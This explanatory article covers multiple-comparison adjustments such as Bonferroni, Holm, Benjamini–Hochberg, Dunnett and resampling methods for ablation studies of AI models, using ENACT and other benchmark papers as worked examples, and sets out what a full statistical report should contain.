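| 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.053 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Significant results** | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure controls the false discovery rate for independent tests, and Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended the proof in 2001 to some kinds of positive dependence. Two-tailed comparisons with a shared baseline don't strictly meet that condition, but the procedure generally still controls the rate for them in simulations.

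ENACT's published numbers are enough to apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the lens results. GPT-5 mini has six lens results with p-values of at most 0.01, and the cutoff for the sixth smallest of 24 p-values is 6 × 0.05 / 24 = 0.0125. All six therefore stay significant, whatever the other 18 p-values are. Bonferroni's cutoff for 24 tests is 0.0021, and we can't tell whether the six results pass it knowing only that their p-values are at most 0.01.

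### Methods that use the dependence

The Bonferroni and Holm procedures allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. In an ablation, researchers know much of the dependence, so they can use a less strict cutoff.

In 1955, Charles Dunnett introduced a test for comparing several treatments with one control, which correspond to the variants and the baseline in an ablation study. Each comparison has an ordinary t-statistic. The cutoff comes from the distribution of the largest |t| among all the comparisons when no treatment has an effect, and it accounts for the correlation of 1/2 between each pair of t-statistics.

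With twelve variants and a large sample, the cutoff is 2.77 standard errors for Dunnett's test and about 2.89 for Bonferroni's adjustment, compared with 1.96 for a single test. In the standard case, a change has to exceed 0.112 under Dunnett's test and 0.117 under Bonferroni's adjustment. Dunnett's threshold is only slightly lower because tests with a correlation of 1/2 are still fairly independent.

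Dunnett's original test assumes independent samples with equal variances. If every condition uses the same questions, the correlation between changes is still 1/2, but the standard errors should come from a paired analysis. Dunnett also recommended collecting more data for the baseline, because its error affects every comparison. With twelve variants, the baseline should have about √12 ≈ 3.5 times as many observations as each variant. For the same total number of answers, this would lower the standard error in an unpaired version of the standard case from 0.040 to 0.035. Pairing lowers it to 0.029 if two conditions' scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, so shared questions are the better choice when possible.

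Resampling methods estimate the dependence from the data. For an ablation like ENACT's, one version works like this:

1. Resample whole recordings, keeping all thirteen scores for each question together.
2. For each variant, calculate how many standard errors its resampled Δ lies from its observed Δ.
3. Record the largest of the twelve distances.

After thousands of repeats, a variant's adjusted p-value is the share of recorded distances at least as large as its own |t|. If the three robot colors lead to almost identical answers, their distances rise and fall together, so testing all three makes the adjusted p-values only slightly larger than testing one would. The Romano–Wolf procedure adds Holm's idea of removing each significant result and repeating the calculation for the rest.

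*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared ten adjustments on simulated and real evaluation data. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more questions, unless a condition has fewer than five right or fewer than five wrong answers. Otherwise, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which refines Holm's by using logical links among comparisons of every pair. For example, if A and C both equal B, they must equal each other. Comparisons with a single baseline have no such links, so for an ablation Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's. Arawjo's simulations treated questions as independent. ENACT has plenty of questions but only 29 recordings, so resampling whole recordings might be less reliable than the 30-question limit suggests.

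The number of random repeats limits how small an adjusted p-value can be. In a set of eight tests, Jiang compared the effect of deleting a chosen direction from a model's internal activity with the effects of deleting 500 random directions. The smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002, which Holm's procedure raises to 0.016. All eight adjusted values were 0.02 or less, so the adjustment didn't change any conclusions. But with 24 tests and 400 repeats, no result could pass Bonferroni's cutoff.

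### The case against adjusting

Some statisticians and scientists think routine adjustment is a mistake. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that it wrongly assumes chance could explain every association in the data. Nature has regularities, so many associations are real, and an adjustment that prevents false positives also hides some of the real ones. Rothman thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

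In 1998, Thomas Perneger added that the evidence for one result shouldn't depend on which other tests the researcher ran. If Wang and colleagues had never tested robot colors, the fisheye images and the model's answers to them would be the same, but the fisheye result would be more significant after Bonferroni's adjustment.

The usual reply is that an adjustment corrects for the selection of results. A reader who looks at the darkest cell of a heatmap has picked the most extreme result, and the most extreme of 24 will often look impressive by chance. Rothman's premise also fits some studies better than others. Geneticists once reported many links between individual genes and common diseases at ordinary significance levels, and few of these held up in larger studies. Researchers who scan the whole genome now usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Ablations are a mixed case, because a fisheye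 lens almost certainly affects accuracy but a robot's color might not.

In 2012, Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima suggested fitting a multilevel model instead, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each estimate towards the group average. The pull is strongest when the estimates vary no more than chance would predict. The earlier corrections to ENACT's drop of 0.13 relied on a guess about how large such changes usually are, whereas a multilevel model estimates this from the heatmap.

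This suits an ablation well because it improves the estimates as well as the list of significant results. But twelve variants give only a rough idea of how much true effects vary, and a simple model would pull the fisheye result towards the robot color results, even though the changes are very different. The model also has to include the shared baseline error, or a baseline that scored high by chance will count as twelve separate signs of harm.

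Mark Rubin argued in 2021 that the need for adjustment depends on the claim. If one significant result out of several is enough to support a claim, the researcher has several chances to be wrong and should adjust. If the claim concerns a single test, or requires every test to be significant, no adjustment is needed. The table applies this to possible claims about ENACT.

| Claim about GPT-5 mini | Results that would support it | Adjust? |
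|---|---|---|
| A fisheye lens lowers forward accuracy | That one test | No |
| Camera settings can affect accuracy | Any of the 12 camera tests | Yes |
| All three lens changes lower accuracy in both tasks | All 6 lens tests | No |
| No robot color changes accuracy by 0.05 or more | Equivalence tests for all 3 colors in both tasks | No |

If a claim requires every test to pass, running many tests does not raise its false-positive risk above 5%. When such a claim is false, at least one of the effects does not exist, and the test for that effect has at most a 5% chance of passing. On this view, ENACT's claim about the lenses needs no adjustment. It is also the strongest result in the heatmaps by either approach.

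Rubin's rule is logically convincing, but it relies on authors to keep to the claims they tested. Authors often test each cell separately and then write a summary that any of the cells could have supported. Readers who can't tell which claim came first are better off with adjusted p-values.

### Choosing the family

Adjusting p-values for multiple tests requires deciding which tests to count. This choice can matter a lot, as it does for ENACT's high camera. In the standard case, the forward drop of 0.13 has an unadjusted p-value of about 0.0014.

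| Family | Tests | Bonferroni-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height, both tasks | 4 | 0.006 |
| All variants for GPT-5 mini | 24 | 0.035 |
| All variants for both models | 48 | 0.07 |
| Both models, with step lengths tested separately | 144 | 0.21 |

The drop is significant under the first two families but not under the other two. The last row is only a rough guide because each separate test would use fewer questions and give a different p-value.

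Published studies differ in which p-values they adjust together as a family. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) adjusts 408 comparisons together in its main analysis, but in another analysis it adjusts each model's 22 comparisons separately. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses Holm's procedure and names each family, including families of 10, 15 and 5 tests. None of these choices is wrong in itself, but a researcher who picks the family after seeing the p-values can pick the one that gives the preferred answer. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by fixing two families beforehand, one for neighboring models on a leaderboard and one for all pairs.

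The most defensible family of tests is the set that could have supported the same claim. For ENACT's claim that camera settings matter, the family is the 12 camera tests for each model, excluding the robot color tests.

The false discovery rate is less sensitive to the size of the family, because the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff depends on the share of tests that are significant. If ENACT's cells were split by step length and all 18 lens results had p-values of at most 0.01, they would still pass, since 18 out of 72 is the same share as 6 out of 24. But this makes the procedure easy to manipulate. In the example with eight p-values, 0.04 is not significant, but adding eight tests with obvious effects, such as replacing every image with a blank one, would make it the 14th smallest of 16. Its cutoff would rise to 0.044, making it significant.

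### Tests that never reach the heatmap

All these adjustments assume that the researcher counts every test. Suppose a researcher tries five camera angles, none of which has any effect, and reports only the one with the lowest p-value. If the tests are independent, that result will be significant 23% of the time. Readers can't correct the p-value because it looks like the result of a single test. If the researcher discloses all five tests, Bonferroni's adjustment works as usual.

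Even without extra variants, a researcher could switch from pairwise accuracy to task accuracy, drop one step length, or add questions until a result becomes significant. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed by simulation that combining four such choices can raise the false positive rate from 5% to 61%. Gelman and Eric Loken later pointed out that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test, if different data would have led to a different test. No adjustment can correct for this, because nobody knows how many tests the researcher might have run.

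ENACT shows no sign of such selection. Wang and colleagues report results for every setting they describe, including those with no significant effect, and they explain some of their choices. For example, they lowered the camera by only 0.25 m because a lower position would have hidden relevant objects. However, they don't say whether they planned all twelve variants before running any of them.

Selection can also happen after publication, when an abstract or a social media post mentions only the significant cells. This is a good reason to include adjusted p-values even in a paper that reports every cell.

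### What adjustment costs

Tests with stricter cutoffs miss more real effects. In the standard case, an unadjusted test detects a true change of 0.10 about 69% of the time. With Bonferroni's adjustment for 24 tests, this falls to about 26%. Reaching 80% power in an unpaired test would take about 375 questions per condition with the adjustment, compared with 190 without it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* similarly reports that adjusting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11.

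*GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares 11 configurations on 110 tasks and adjusts the p-values for all 55 pairs with Holm's procedure. Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting didn't, and Opus 4.8 solved 5 that Fable 5 didn't. The adjustment raises the paired p-value from 0.003 to 0.070, so the table labels the pair a "tie". That label is misleading, because Fable 5 solved 16 more tasks, a lead of about 15 percentage points. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would give this pair an adjusted p-value of about 0.005.

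Calling a non-significant result a "tie" repeats the mistake of reading it as evidence of no effect, and adjustment makes that mistake easier. With Bonferroni's cutoff for 24 tests, a change as large as 0.12 in an ENACT cell could still be non-significant in the standard case. Adjustment makes false claims of change less likely, but it doesn't support claims of robustness such as ENACT's.

*Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) handles non-significant results better. In one of its ablations of a code translation system, the share of programs that compiled fell by 6 points (p = 0.263). According to a note with the table, 100 test cases can reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more, so readers should treat smaller differences as estimates, not as evidence of no effect.

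Adjustment sometimes changes few results. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all 36 pairs of nine models, and 34 of the differences remain significant. Mandujano Reyes compared six similar models on 1,497 questions and found that 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before adjustment and 3 did after either Bonferroni's or Holm's procedure. Results very close to a cutoff are uncertain whatever the method. One of those 3, for example, was no longer significant under another reasonable analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

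### Two reanalyses

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts in 2025, reexamines a well-known paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. Mirzadeh's team tested 25 models on 100 school math problems and on new versions of them with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and the team concluded that language models don't reason formally.

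The post first tests each model separately. Four of the 25 differences are significant at the 5% level, and one of those four is an improvement. The post doesn't adjust these p-values, although 25 tests would produce 1.25 false positives on average if there were no real differences. Four or more would occur only 3% of the time if the tests were independent. But several of the models are versions of each other, and all of them answered the same 100 original problems, so the actual probability of four or more false positives is higher.

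The post then replaces the 25 tests with one joint test of whether scores tend to fall across seven models, each from a different family. The p-value is 0.047 for the largest model in each family and 0.078 for the smallest. This is a good way to deal with many tests, because a single test of the general claim needs no adjustment and can detect a small drop that all the models share. The post calls the evidence weak, which seems right. Adjusting for the two selections would raise 0.047 to 0.094, and choosing unrelated models doesn't remove the luck of using one set of 100 problems.

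The result was much clearer for problems with irrelevant details added. All 25 models did significantly worse, and the joint p-value was 0.016, the smallest possible in this test with seven models.

The reanalysis in *evalci* shows how much can depend on the choice of error rate. Its three non-significant gaps between neighboring models on MMLU come from applying Holm's adjustment to all 36 pairs. The adjustment covers all 36 because a ranking implies an order for every pair, even if a reader cares only about neighbors. The three gaps share an adjusted p-value of 0.065 because Holm's procedure never gives a larger unadjusted p-value a smaller adjusted one.

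A rough calculation from the published accuracies gives these three gaps unadjusted p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03, so all three would be significant without adjustment. They would also be significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because all 36 p-values are below 0.05. The conclusion that the three gaps could be noise therefore depends on requiring a 95% chance of no false positives anywhere in the ranking. The reanalysis also used an unpaired test because the answers to individual questions were not public. A paired test might have found significant differences between some of these models even after Holm's adjustment.

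### What a full report contains

The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values lists six principles. One is that proper inference requires full reporting. Researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored, how they decided what data to collect, which analyses they ran and every p-value they calculated. Two others are that a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, and that a conclusion shouldn't depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

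A 2019 editorial in one of the association's journals went further and urged researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". Some readers took this for official policy, and the association's president set up a task force, whose members included Benjamini. In its 2021 statement, the task force defended p-values and significance tests as useful when properly applied and interpreted. It added that anyone who needs a threshold should base it on the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. The two positions differ on the value of thresholds, but both are compatible with a heatmap that shows the exact p-value and size of every change.

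For an ablation, a full report would contain:

- every condition the researchers tested, including any they dropped, and which ones they planned in advance
- the number of questions and of recordings or other clusters behind each cell
- Δ, its confidence interval and the exact unadjusted p-value for each cell
- the adjusted p-values, with the method, the family and the reason for choosing it
- an equivalence test or an exclusion bound for each claim that a change made no difference
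- the score for each question under each condition

A study that doesn't adjust its p-values can still help readers, with little extra work, by saying what an adjustment would change. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), which tests ways to improve a robot-control model, states that its results are unadjusted. It reports that with an adjustment, its main effect would remain significant, several marginal ablation results would not, and its findings of equivalence would be at risk because the intervals would widen.

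The question-level scores are the most valuable item, because readers can use them to calculate most of the others. ENACT's ablations have 13 conditions, 300 questions and two models, so a small file could hold all 7,800 scores. If it also identified the recording behind each question, readers could replace the unpaired tests with paired and clustered ones and adjust the p-values for whichever family of tests they prefer.
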